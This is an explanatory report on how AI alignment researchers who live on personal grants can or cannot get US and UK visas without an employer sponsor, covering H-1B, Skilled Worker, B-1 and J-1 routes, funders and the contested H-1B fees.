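# Visas for AI Alignment Researchers Without an Employer Sponsor

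## Who does alignment research on personal grants, and how do work visas work?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, universities or non-profits. Others are independent and live on personal grants, which funders pay to individuals for research without an employment contract. Having no employer mainly causes trouble when these researchers want to move abroad. The field is mostly based in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and most US and UK work visas start with an employer who applies for the worker, pays a wage and is accountable to the government.

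Jacques Thibodeau, a Canadian independent researcher, asked for visa advice on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, discussion sites that many alignment researchers read. He wanted to move abroad for several years. As a Canadian, he could get some special visas for both countries he was considering, but only if he had a "job". He could also live in London for two years without one, but would then need a job to stay, which felt to him like a gamble. Somebody had suggested trying a university, and he wondered whether one would sign off on his visa while he continued to raise his own money. He also asked whether any organisation sponsored visas for independent researchers. He was happy to stay in Canada and work with people remotely, but wanted to know his options before deciding.

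Nobody replied in the LessWrong thread, though one reader sent him a private message suggesting universities. The only person who answered on the EA Forum did not know and pointed him to LessWrong. Some visa routes did exist, but the lack of answers suggests that the community had no standard answer to give him.

Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, later co-founded Coordinal Research, a non-profit that builds software to speed up alignment research. In one later comment, he introduced himself as Jacques and said he worked from Montreal.

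Dragon God, a pseudonymous master's student in theoretical computer science in the UK, described the same problem in *Dragon God's Shortform*. The student wanted to spend a year or two on independent research or further study, but thought visa constraints made that barely viable. One alternative was a PhD at the same university. Another was to return to software engineering and find an employer who would sponsor a visa, but the student expected that to waste years.

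### What alignment theory is, and why individuals do it

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, defines the field as the study of how to build AI that does what people mean it to do, causes no harmful side effects and stays under human control. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train or probe an existing model and measure what happens. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical part. A theorist might ask what it means for a system to have a goal, or whether two minds that learn about the same world will arrive at the same concepts. Theorists also study corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goals would favour resisting. They produce definitions, theorems and long essays, and they need a lot of time but little equipment beyond a computer.

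Low cost is one reason a person can do this research alone. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a stronger one. It argues that the field has no paradigm, meaning that researchers agree neither on the answers nor on how to frame the questions. John Wentworth, who left a data science job in late 2018 and received his first alignment grant about a year later, compared the field to optics before Newton. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that each writer on optics in that period had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Wentworth thought that someone not tied to an existing organisation's agenda is well placed to find a new framing in such a field. The drawback is that the researcher must spend a lot of effort explaining that framing to everyone else.

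Not all funders have shared his enthusiasm for working alone. Thomas Larsen, who assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), encouraged one applicant to look for a post at an AI safety organisation because he thought people there were generally more productive than independent researchers. He recommended the grant anyway, since such posts were scarce and the applicant might not get one. Some researchers therefore prefer to be independent, while others do it as a second choice and would presumably take a sponsored job if offered one.

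Credentials matter less for personal grants than in a university. Wentworth never went to graduate school, and he told newcomers that they didn't need a PhD. He said a clear research plan, a reference from somebody the LTFF's managers trusted, or good public writing could persuade the fund, with LessWrong posts as the main example of such writing. A researcher can therefore win a grant with few of the journal articles, degrees and prizes that an immigration officer would recognise.

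### How a personal grant works

Wentworth wrote that independent research legally means self-employment "and everything that goes with it". He expected to make about $90,000 in 2021. His applications took about a day each to write, and decisions came back in about a month. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, written around the same time, is a less cheerful account by a researcher who had settled on $5,000 a month and called himself "essentially a freelancer". He paid his own social insurance from that income and tried to save for periods without funding, and he took time off to do his accounts. He had nine months of support between January 2019 and January 2020. He left the field after two funds rejected him, as he knew of no organisation that would hire him remotely.

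For years the LTFF, which opened in 2017 and made grants from donations, was the usual place to apply. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million. The average grant was about $37,000, though the list includes organisations and events as well as individuals. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications, and its median response time was 29 days.

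The stipends for theory in that report vary widely. Wentworth received $180,000 for a year, or $15,000 a month. Matt MacDermott received $24,000 for three months of work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months on similar questions, and Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of study and research while starting a group in Buenos Aires. Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 covered half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, paid the other half. Thibodeau, who had the same visa problem but was building tools more than doing theory, received $22,000 for three months to work on a dataset and a tool for alignment researchers.

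Part of the spread comes from how the fund set its amounts. Its managers often offered roughly 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry in their planned location, so moving from a cheap city to Berkeley would raise the starting figure. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, also thought that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. The fund provided no insurance, office or operational support.

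Those figures are out of date. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts only 20 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and the fund closed in August 2026. Its outgoing head wrote in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals were among the kinds that were legally complex for its parent charity. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a seed grant of about $1 million. Individuals can apply, and grants should typically stay below $150,000, but its managers put much of their emphasis on new organisations. As of November 1, 2026, the public database showed none of its grants.

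The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has far more money, most of it historically from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million, against $34.33 million in all of 2025. But SFF only recommends grants for independent researchers who have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives a project's grants and legally runs the project. A recommendation is also less firm than a contract. In October 2026, SFF withdrew one it had made to Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable, and its funders did not pay the remainder.

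Manifund works on a smaller scale. Applicants post proposals in public, and "regrantors", people whom Manifund trusts with a budget, decide what to fund. Manifund (2025) gave $5,000 to $50,000 as the usual range, though the itemised list in its *Where regrantors give* includes many smaller grants. Between April 2025 and June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million, roughly half of them for $5,000 or less. Some paid for a single trip to a conference. Larger grants can support a person for months. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), $25,000 in 2023 enabled six months of work by Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher.

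Newer sources have partly filled the gap that the LTFF left. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, almost all of it within the year. It offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time AI safety or biosecurity work. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) introduced a platform on which several funders share applications and split costs. The platform accepts individuals and people outside the United States, and a company attached to it can sign the contract if the recipient is not a charity.

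Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that normally pay out to registered charities. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explained that an independent researcher who wants money from such an account has to find a fiscal sponsor to receive it. A researcher may therefore already receive grant money through an organisation without being anyone's employee.

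A theorist looking for funding in late 2026 has more places to apply than in 2023. Grants still tend to last a few months to a year, while several of the visas below last three to five years, so anyone who moves on a grant is relying on renewals.

### The vocabulary of visas

US law distinguishes a visa from a status. A visa lets its holder travel to the border and ask to enter in a particular category. Status is the permission the border officer grants, which sets how long the person may stay and what they may do. A visa can expire while the status continues, and someone already in the country can sometimes change status without leaving. Most Canadians don't need a visa for a temporary stay in the United States, but they still need a status that allows what they plan to do. In Britain, people use "visa" for both permission to enter and permission to stay.

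In immigration law, a sponsor is the organisation that the government holds responsible for a foreign worker or visitor. For workers this is usually the employer. For exchange visitors to the United States it is an organisation approved by the State Department, which need not be the one paying. Thibodeau's idea of a university that would sign for him while he brought his own grant therefore made sense, though a given university might not agree to it. Covering all of somebody's living costs does not make a funder a sponsor in this sense, and a fiscal sponsor is not one either unless it takes on that separate legal role.

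Several US visa categories start with a petition, in which a petitioner asks US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to classify a named person, the beneficiary, for that category. If USCIS approves the petition, the beneficiary must still apply for the visa at a consulate, or for the new status from inside the country. In a few categories, researchers may self-petition, which means they file for themselves. The UK has no exact equivalent to self-petitioning, but its Global Talent visa, for leaders and potential leaders in research, the arts or technology, comes close. According to *Alternatives to visa sponsorship*, guidance from the London School of Economics, this visa does not depend on a job offer, so anyone who meets the criteria can apply without the university's support.

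A temporary visa admits a person for a set period and purpose, often to work for one named employer. Permanent residence removes most of those conditions. Americans call it a green card, and the British call it settlement or indefinite leave to remain. A permanent resident can work for any employer or none, so a gap between two grants threatens the researcher's income but not their right to stay.

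These are the main routes a researcher on a personal grant might try. The lengths are the usual maximums, and nearly every route has conditions too detailed for a table.

| Route | Who must apply | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US business visitor (B-1) | The researcher | Usually up to six months a visit |
| US exchange visitor (J-1) | The researcher, once an approved sponsor has accepted him or her | Up to five years for a research scholar |
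| US O-1A, for extraordinary ability in fields such as science | A US employer or agent files the petition | Up to three years at first, then extensions |
| US H-1B, for skilled employees, through a university or fiscal sponsor | The organisation, as employer | Up to three years at a time, normally six in all |
| US green card for extraordinary ability (EB-1A) or work in the national interest (EB-2 NIW) | The researcher can self-petition | Permanent |
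| UK Global Talent visa | The researcher, in most cases after a designated body has endorsed him or her | Up to five years at a time |
| UK youth and graduate visas | The researcher | Usually two or three years |

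## Why does a grant not count as a job in US and UK immigration law?

The standard work visas, the H-1B in the United States and the Skilled Worker visa in Britain, both require a job offer. A funder who makes a personal grant pays for a research plan and usually takes on none of an employer's duties. A foreign researcher could not have used a grant like Wentworth's to apply for either visa, even though its $180,000 for one year was more than many salaried researchers earn.

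### Who can file an H-1B petition

An H-1B worker can't apply alone. A "United States employer" normally has to file the petition. The Department of Homeland Security's *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024) requires that employer to have a genuine job offer for the worker, a legal presence in the United States where it can be served with court papers, and a federal tax number. Most American funders would meet the last two requirements but not the first, because they are offering a grant rather than a job.

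The department first proposed that the job be "non-speculative". After commenters objected, it changed the term to "bona fide" and added that an employer need not list day-to-day assignments for the whole period. A job in alignment theory is therefore not ruled out just because the employer can't predict what the researcher will be working on in two years. The employer must still show that the position exists when it files, and officers can ask for contracts as proof.

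Supervision is a less obvious problem. Until January 2025, the definition of an employer also referred to the power to hire, pay, fire and supervise the worker. The new rule dropped that wording, but the Department of Labor, which enforces H-1B wage rules, still uses the common-law test of employment, which depends mainly on who has the right to control how the work is done. A funder that reads a progress report every few months has no such right. The freedom from an organisation's agenda that Wentworth valued therefore counts against the researcher.

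The US government also wants an employer it can check on. USCIS officers can phone the employer, visit the workplace and interview staff, and the agency can deny or revoke the petition if the employer refuses to cooperate. An approval ends automatically if the employer goes out of business or reports that the worker has left. With a personal grant, the government can inspect or penalise only the researcher.

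Two provisions look like ways around this. The first lets a US agent petition for people in traditionally self-employed occupations, but an agent acting as the employer must guarantee the wages and other terms by contract. An agent that only forwards a donor's money would therefore not qualify.

The second lets a worker own the company that petitions. A researcher could in principle form a US company, have funders pay their grants into it and draw a salary. The Department of Homeland Security limits the first approval and the first extension to 18 months each if the worker owns more than half of the company or holds most of the votes. The owner must also spend most of their time on the specialised work described in the petition rather than on running the business. This is probably the closest an H-1B comes to self-sponsorship, but the company must still meet every other condition, including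 selection in the lottery, and have a reliable enough income to make payroll.

### The guaranteed wage

Before petitioning, the employer must get the Department of Labor to certify a labor condition application (LCA), a set of promises about pay and working conditions. The central promise is to pay the required wage for the entire period of authorised employment. The required wage is the higher of the actual wage, which the employer pays other people with similar experience in the same job, and the prevailing wage, which is typically the average for that occupation in the local area.

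The form of the payment matters as much as the amount. The federal regulation *What is the first LCA requirement, regarding wages?* (eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules) counts wages only if they appear in the employer's payroll records as earnings. The employer must withhold income tax and normally pay social security contributions. It must also offer the worker the same benefits, such as health insurance, that it offers American staff. A self-employed grantee who receives exactly the prevailing wage therefore doesn't have a qualifying wage, because no employer has paid it through a payroll.

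It is harder to say how often grants would fall below the prevailing wage. Even a stipend at 70% of industry pay, which the LTFF often offered, could meet the lowest of the four prevailing-wage levels. The lowest level is around the 17th percentile of pay and the highest is around the 67th. The Department of Labor proposed in March 2026 to raise them to the 34th and 88th percentiles, but the increase was not in effect as of December 4, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). Iván Godoy's $6,000 for six months in Buenos Aires would be below any plausible prevailing wage for professional work in California, though larger theory grants might not be.

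Gaps between grants are a bigger obstacle. An independent researcher can live on savings for three months while waiting for a funder's decision, but an H-1B employer can't simply suspend the salary. The Department of Labor requires employers to pay the full wage for "nonproductive time", such as when they have no work to assign, and that duty generally lasts until a genuine termination. If an employer underpays, the department can order it to make up the difference after giving it the opportunity for a hearing, and can also impose civil penalties. A small organisation that relied on a one-year grant to hire a theorist would take on these risks. It could limit them by requesting only one year of H-1B status, but it would then need to file again for an extension.

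The researcher can't cover all the costs, either. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62* (2008) bars employers from letting an H-1B worker pay the USCIS petition fee, even voluntarily.

Australians have their own version of this visa, the E-3, and citizens of Chile and Singapore have the H-1B1. The wage regulation covers these too, so neither helps a researcher without an employer.

### The degree requirement

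An H-1B job must be in a "specialty occupation". Broadly, this means that the work requires highly specialised knowledge and that the minimum for entry is normally a bachelor's degree or higher in a directly related field. The 2024 rule defines "directly related" as a logical connection between the degree and the duties. An employer may accept several fields, such as mathematics and computer science, if each has that connection, but a job that accepts any general degree does not qualify.

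The test applies first to the position and then to the person. To show that the position qualifies, an employer can point to what similar organisations require, to its own usual practice, or to duties so complex that people normally need a degree to perform them. A research post in alignment theory could probably pass on the last ground. A personal grant has no position to test. An employer could undermine its own petition if it advertised a research job on terms like those of the LTFF's grants, open to anyone who had written good LessWrong posts, with or without a degree.

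Somebody without a degree may still qualify. USCIS can count three years of specialised training or work as one year of university if the experience meets its standards. Replacing a four-year degree this way takes twelve years, so this route is of little use to a self-taught researcher of 25.

### The cap and the lottery

Congress limits new H-1B workers to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 places for people with a master's degree or higher from a US university. When employers want more than that, USCIS holds a lottery, so even a perfect petition may never reach an officer. Universities and non-profit research organisations are cap-exempt, meaning they can petition without entering the lottery.

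The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect on February 27, 2026, changed the lottery. Previously each candidate had the same chance within a given draw. Now USCIS compares the offered salary with the four prevailing-wage levels for that occupation and area, and candidates get from one entry for a Level I salary to four for a Level IV salary.

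National Law Review's *H-1B Program Update* (2026) gives the government's estimates of the resulting odds:

| Wage level | Entries | Estimated chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15.29% |
| II | 2 | 30.58% |
| III | 3 | 45.87% |
| IV | 4 | 61.16% |

The old average was about 29.59%, so a Level I worker's chance has roughly halved. If those odds held and an employer tried three years in a row, a Level I candidate would have about a 39% chance of being selected at least once, compared with 94% for a Level IV candidate. If a non-profit isn't cap-exempt and pays a theorist a modest Bay Area salary, the theorist's odds are likely to be near the bottom of the table. The department received 2,731 public comments on the rule but didn't change the text. It rejected exemptions for small businesses and argued that entry-level jobs would still have a meaningful chance of selection.

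The H-1B calendar also fits grants poorly. In 2026, employers registered candidates from March 4 to March 19, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*. Selections were due by March 31, and employers could file petitions from April 1. New workers under the cap generally start on October 1, when the government's fiscal year begins. A six-month grant that began in March would have run out before its holder could start work.

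### Why the US government insists on an employer

According to the Department of Homeland Security, Congress wanted to help employers fill shortages of highly skilled workers but worried that too much foreign labour would depress wages in the long run. The law therefore includes a cap and wage rules to protect American workers. The weighted lottery also encourages employers to offer higher pay, because the department regards the use of H-1B workers in relatively low-paid, low-skilled jobs as a significant abuse.

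The rules are also supposed to protect the foreign worker. The US Department of Labor prohibits employers from charging workers a penalty for leaving the job early or retaliating against anyone who reports a violation. An employee who can be deported after losing a job is in a weak position to complain, so it makes sense to put the legal duties on the employer.

These reasons apply only partly to independent researchers. A donor who pays a theorist to work on corrigibility has not obviously filled a job that an American would otherwise have had, and nobody profits from underpaying the theorist. But a general exemption for grants would be easy to exploit. A company could call its foreign programmers "grantees", pay them a small stipend and avoid the wage rules. Immigration officers would need a way to tell a real research grant from disguised employment, and a letter from a funder wouldn't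 be enough. This is a good argument against accepting every grant, but a weaker one against a narrow route in which the government approves particular funders and holds them responsible.

### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation that restricted the entry of new H-1B workers unless their employers paid $100,000. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, his main justification was that employers were using the programme to hold down salaries. He also claimed that some abuses threatened national security. The measure took effect two days later and was to last for a year.

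It wasn't clear who had to pay the fee until USCIS issued guidance on October 20, which is listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's chronology of the policy. The fee applied mainly to new petitions for people who were outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa. People already in the country could usually change to H-1B status without paying it. The fee would therefore have applied to a researcher applying from Montreal, but normally not to a foreign student finishing a degree at Berkeley. Exceptions in the national interest were to be "extraordinarily rare" and required, among other things, that no American was available for the role.

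Lawyers disagreed about whether cap-exempt employers had to pay the fee. National Law Review listed their petitions as exempt, but the October guidance contained no such exception, and the Association of American Universities had joined the US Chamber of Commerce in suing over the fee. Universities hiring from abroad therefore probably did have to pay.

On December 23, 2025, a federal judge in Washington, DC, rejected that lawsuit and upheld the fee under the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. The judge accepted the proclamation's account that H-1B workers lower American wages without deciding whether it was true, and required only a rational connection between the fee and a legitimate government interest. The plaintiffs appealed.

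A group of states had more success in Massachusetts. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the policy, holding that it imposed a tax Congress had never authorised and that the agencies had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how they make rules. The government appealed and asked for a stay, which would have let it collect the fee during the appeal. The First Circuit denied the stay on July 24, but the appeal continued. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) mistakenly describes this ruling as the denial of an appeal.

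Trump extended the proclamation for another year on September 18, 2026. Twelve days later, Judge Haywood Gilliam in California issued a preliminary injunction in a separate case brought by a nurse recruitment company, unions, schools and religious groups. According to Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs, he left the proclamation in place but blocked the agency policies that enforced it, both original and extended, until the agencies notify the public and allow comment. NDTV Profit's *More H-1B Visa Curbs?* reports that in October USCIS began to approve some petitions without the payment, although others remained stuck. The government has appealed Gilliam's ruling as well.

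The administration is also trying to charge a similar amount by a different method. In late August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition under the annual cap, including those for people already in the United States. The fee would not apply to renewals or cap-exempt petitions. The department argues that it may set fees to cover the cost of the whole immigration system, including work by other departments. AIP calls this a novel reading of the law and expects lawsuits.

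Barnes & Thornburg cite an official estimate that the fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year. At $103,265 per petition, that is roughly 85,000 petitions, the entire annual allocation, so the estimate seems to assume that employers would still fill every place at the new price. Large technology companies might pay it for some staff, but for a small alignment organisation, the fee for one researcher would be almost three times the LTFF's average grant of about $37,000.

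As of December 4, 2026, Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm reported that the $100,000 payment was still unenforceable and the $103,265 fee was not final. The weighted lottery remained in force. An employer that registers a researcher in March 2027 can't be sure what the petition will cost.

### The UK Skilled Worker visa

Britain controls its skilled worker route mainly by licensing employers, and has no lottery. An organisation that wants to hire from abroad first applies to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for a sponsor licence. It must show that it operates lawfully in the UK, appoint people to manage the sponsorship, and satisfy officials that it can carry out its duties as a sponsor. A funder based in San Francisco would not normally have a licence, and a British charity that only makes grants has little reason to get one.

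The sponsor then issues a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record of the job, its occupation code and its salary. The worker uses the certificate's reference number to apply for the visa. The vacancy must be genuine and generally at graduate level. Unlike the H-1B rules, the British rules are based mainly on the skill level of the occupation, so the worker does not necessarily need a degree. This makes the visa somewhat easier for a self-taught researcher to get once they have an employer.

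On July 22, 2025, the UK government raised the general salary threshold from £38,700 to £41,700 a year. Employers must pay at least that or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher. Lower thresholds apply to some people, including recent graduates and those with a relevant science PhD, for whom the minimum became £33,400. Only guaranteed basic pay counts toward these thresholds.

Many alignment grants are large enough to meet the general salary threshold. Matt MacDermott's grant of $24,000 for three months, for example, is equivalent to $96,000 a year, well above that. But the grant was a fixed sum covering only those three months, and no employer had guaranteed it as a salary.

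Sponsors must also keep records and tell the Home Office if the worker fails to start, stops attending or leaves the job. Officials can inspect sponsors and suspend or revoke their licences, which would put every other sponsored employee's visa at risk. When a job ends early, the Home Office usually shortens the worker's permission to stay to 60 days. Ministers defend strict sponsorship as a way to prevent undercutting and exploitation. They said the 2025 changes were also meant to reduce net migration and push employers to train people in Britain.

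An employer might reasonably hesitate to stretch the meaning of "job" for one researcher, because it could lose its ability to hire anyone from abroad if the Home Office disagreed.

### A paid fellowship without a sponsor

The legal meaning of employment can be narrow enough to exclude a paid fellowship, as a case on Manifund shows. A machine learning researcher, identified only as L, had published at NeurIPS and EMNLP, two leading AI conferences. Anthropic offered L a fellowship to work on AI safety and would fund L's pay. But the fellowship did not meet the criteria for employment, so Anthropic could not sponsor the visa L needed to work in the UK.

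L was in a much stronger position than most independent researchers. A large company had chosen L, was paying for the work and would presumably have provided some supervision. An Anthropic employee had also referred L for the grant. But a sponsored visa depends on the legal relationship between the worker and the organisation, and a fellow's relationship did not qualify.

The request was for $4,000 to cover the costs of a visa:

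| Expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Visa application fee | $440 |
| Appointment fee | $95 |
| Health surcharge | $2,150 |
| Visa processing fee | $1,315 |
| Total | $4,000 |

More than half was for the health surcharge, which most migrants pay in advance for access to the National Health Service. The amount is close to two years of the surcharge at the reduced rate for young people on a Youth Mobility visa, so L may have planned to use that visa, which doesn't require an employer.

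The proposal called the grant "high leverage" because Anthropic was already covering L's pay. That is a fair argument if L qualified for a visa without a sponsor, since $4,000 would then make a fully funded research post possible. The same $4,000 would have achieved nothing for a researcher who did not qualify, because a funder can pay visa fees but can't make a fellowship into a job.

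## Can a visitor or exchange visa cover a research stay in the United States?

Neither the business visitor visa (B-1) nor the exchange visitor visa (J-1) requires an employer, so a researcher on a personal grant can visit the United States on either. The B-1 suits a stay of a few weeks or months, and the researcher applies without a sponsor. The J-1 can last a year or more, but a sponsor approved by the State Department must take responsibility for the visitor.

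### Business visits on a B-1 or ESTA

The State Department's *U.S. Business Visas (B-1) and Allowable Uses* lists independent research among the activities open to B-1 visitors, along with attending conferences and consulting business associates. Employment is not allowed. Citizens of countries in the Visa Waiver Program can do the same things without a visa by getting an online travel authorisation called ESTA. Canadians like Thibodeau can usually ask for B-1 status at the border. A theorist who wants to spend two months in Berkeley writing a paper seems to fit the description well.

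The visitor must still convince officials that the stay is temporary. *Tourists and Business Visitors and Mexican Border Crossing Cards*, the State Department's instructions to consular officers, requires a residence abroad that the applicant does not intend to abandon, a stay of limited length, and specific, realistic plans for the whole stay. UC San Diego's *B-1/B-2 Visitor for Business/Pleasure* advises academic visitors to be ready to show ties to their home country, such as a job or a place on a degree course. An independent researcher may have neither. Repeated long visits make it harder to show a residence abroad, because "residence" means the place where a person actually lives most of the time.

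The payment rules are awkward for people on grants. A B-1 visitor may not receive a salary from a US source for services connected with the visit, though an American organisation may cover the reasonable cost of travel, lodging, meals and other basics. Money from outside the United States is simpler. UC San Diego tells visitors they can support themselves with savings, funds from a home institution or a government grant, as long as the money is not US wages.

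It is less clear whether a visitor can live on a grant from an American funder. Such a grant arguably isn't a salary, since the researcher performs no services for the funder. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, applies a stricter rule to its own visitors. Its *B-1/WB Temporary Visitors* bars them from receiving a salary "or other payment" from a US source, apart from expenses and occasional honoraria. Wentworth's $15,000 a month was probably well above the cost of a simple visit, so an officer who took NIH's view could object to a grant like his. A grant that reimburses flights and rent would be easier to defend.

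Honoraria are too limited to live on. A university can pay a B-1 visitor for something like a guest lecture, but the activity can last at most nine days at one institution, and the visitor can't have accepted such payments from more than five institutions in six months. Another provision lets some professionals do H-1B-type work on a B-1 while a foreign company keeps them on its payroll, but that doesn't help a researcher who has no employer in any country.

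A B-1 visitor can stay for up to six months at first and can ask USCIS for up to six more. An ESTA visitor can stay for at most 90 days. According to Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, ESTA visitors cannot extend their stay or change status from inside the country. B-1 visitors can sometimes change status, but UC San Diego warns that someone who enters on a B-1 while secretly planning to switch to a J-1 may be guilty of misrepresentation.

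A border officer can also decide that the B-1 is the wrong category, and UC San Diego has seen officers turn research visitors away and tell them to come back on a J-1. It therefore recommends the J-1 for most academic visits and reserves the B-1 for short, unpaid research with little supervision. Its guidance and Stony Brook University's *Inviting B-1 & Visa Waiver (VW) Visitors* both rule out the B-1 for research that would benefit the host university.

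UC San Diego attributes that condition to the State Department. The department's own list doesn't attach it to independent research, so the universities may be more cautious than they need to be. Their caution is reasonable, though, because a visitor who misjudges the rules may have to give up the trip. A theorist who works alone and posts the results online has a fairly strong case, but someone who works in an organisation's office on its research agenda has a weaker one.

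### Why MATS's practice matters

MATS is a 12-week training programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. It takes foreign participants every year and has used both visitor and exchange visas for them.

MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Winter 2026 programme described it as a "scientific and educational seminar and independent research program". Foreign participants could therefore apply for a B-1 visa, which would let them stay up to 180 days, or use ESTA for up to 90. The programme ran for 82 days, from January 5 to March 27, just within the ESTA limit. People who couldn't get into the United States in time could work from the London office.

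This use of the B-1 was plausible but not very safe. MATS participants had weekly mentor meetings, research managers, a compulsory research plan and a final symposium, and UC San Diego would send anyone in a "formally structured program" to the J-1. The State Department also tells consular officers that people who want practical experience through on-the-job training need a different visa, such as a J-1 where a suitable exchange programme exists.

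By November 2026, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* offered J-1 visas to Winter 2027 participants from outside the United States and no longer mentioned the B-1 or ESTA. MATS gives no reason for the change. The length of the main programme can't explain it, because the programme still lasts 82 days, from January 19 to April 10.

Two other changes to MATS might affect whether a B-1 visitor visa covers it. A separate non-profit, AI Safety Support, used to pay a stipend of $14,400, but MATS now pays $19,200 itself. MATS also pays for travel, housing and weekday meals, so it would be hard to describe the whole stipend as reimbursement of living costs. The optional extension used to last four to six months and now lasts either six or twelve. Someone who stayed in Berkeley for the main programme and the six-month extension would need about nine months, which is longer than a B-1 visitor's first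 stay.

The J-1 has brought a new restriction on part-time work. MATS lets some exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week, but those who need a J-1 can do this only remotely or from the UK. MATS doesn't explain this either. The rules for J-1 trainees and interns, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Professors and research scholars*, require at least 32 hours a week, which would explain the restriction if MATS uses one of those categories.

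London remains an option for people who can't get a US visa, but MATS offers no visa support there. Participants need their own right to do the research in Britain, where the visitor rules are different.

### How a J-1 works

A J-1 involves a visitor, an approved sponsor and a host, which is where the visitor works. A university is often both sponsor and host. A smaller organisation can host visitors without becoming a sponsor if an approved sponsor agrees to let it host them under the sponsor's designation.

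For a researcher, the process usually goes like this:

1. The host accepts the researcher. Under eCFR's *Professors and research scholars*, the sponsor can't issue the main document to a Research Scholar before this.
2. The sponsor checks the researcher's eligibility and funding, then issues Form DS-2019, which certifies the programme and its dates. It also records the visitor and the place of work in SEVIS, the government's database of students and exchange visitors.
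3. The researcher pays a SEVIS fee and applies for the visa at a US consulate.
4. A border officer admits the researcher in J-1 status.

A J-1 visa requires no petition to USCIS and has no lottery. Berkeley Lab's *J-1 Visa* estimates a month for the laboratory's own paperwork and a week to several months for the visa.

Researchers can also fund their own stay. Berkeley Lab accepts funding from the laboratory, a government or the visitor. It asks for proof of $1,600 for the researcher, $600 for a spouse and $300 for each child, presumably per month. A personal grant can therefore support a J-1 application if the sponsor accepts the evidence, even though it does not help an H-1B petition.

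Three J-1 categories could suit an alignment theorist:

| Category | Purpose | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Research Scholar | Conducting research, or observing or consulting on a research project | Five years |
| Short-Term Scholar | Short visits to lecture, observe, consult, train or demonstrate skills | Six months, with no extension |
| Specialist | Observing, consulting or demonstrating expert skills | One year |

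The Research Scholar category is the most natural fit. Its definition in the eCFR covers work at universities, research institutions, corporate laboratories, libraries, museums and "similar types of institutions". The rules exclude candidates for tenure-track jobs but don't mention a degree, so a self-taught researcher could qualify in principle, although a university may well have its own requirements.

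The Short-Term Scholar category is more flexible than its official purpose suggests. Berkeley Lab uses it for experiments and collaborative research and lets people return after a substantial break if the new visit has a different objective.

Specialists must be experts and, according to the University of Houston's *Regulations for J-1 Short-Term Scholars and Specialists*, can't fill a permanent or long-term job. A sponsor might hesitate to put a theorist in this category, because it isn't obvious that someone who spends a year proving theorems is "observing, consulting, or demonstrating."

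A Research Scholar can accept outside pay for occasional lectures and short consultations only if they relate to the programme and the sponsor approves them first. The sponsor needs letters from the payer and the researcher's supervisor. These rules make it difficult to earn money between grants through freelance programming.

### The two-year home-residence rule

Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. Lawyers call this rule 212(e), after the section of immigration law that contains it.

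The rule can apply to visitors funded by the US government or their own government. According to the regulation reproduced by NAFSA, an association for international education, it also applies to people who come to work in a field that the State Department lists as short of skills in their country. The rule also covers foreign doctors who come for graduate medical training.

Most private alignment grants wouldn't trigger the rule, but government funding might. A British theorist who spent a year in Berkeley on a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute could become subject to it, while a colleague funded by Manifund would not, unless the skills list applied. Researchers with a choice of funders should check whether the rule would apply before accepting a grant.

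Time in a third country doesn't count toward the two years. UC Santa Cruz's *Twelve-month bar after Previous J Participation* explains that the two years can be made up of separate periods, but the person must physically spend them in their country of legal permanent residence. A researcher from a listed country who moved to London after a J-1 would still have the full two years to complete.

People subject to the rule can still get an O-1, but according to WashU, a university in St. Louis, they can't change to that status from inside the United States. They have to get the visa at a consulate abroad, which could refuse them even after USCIS has approved the petition.

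### The bars on repeat visits

A separate set of rules limits how soon someone can return as a Research Scholar. It applies whoever paid for the visit.

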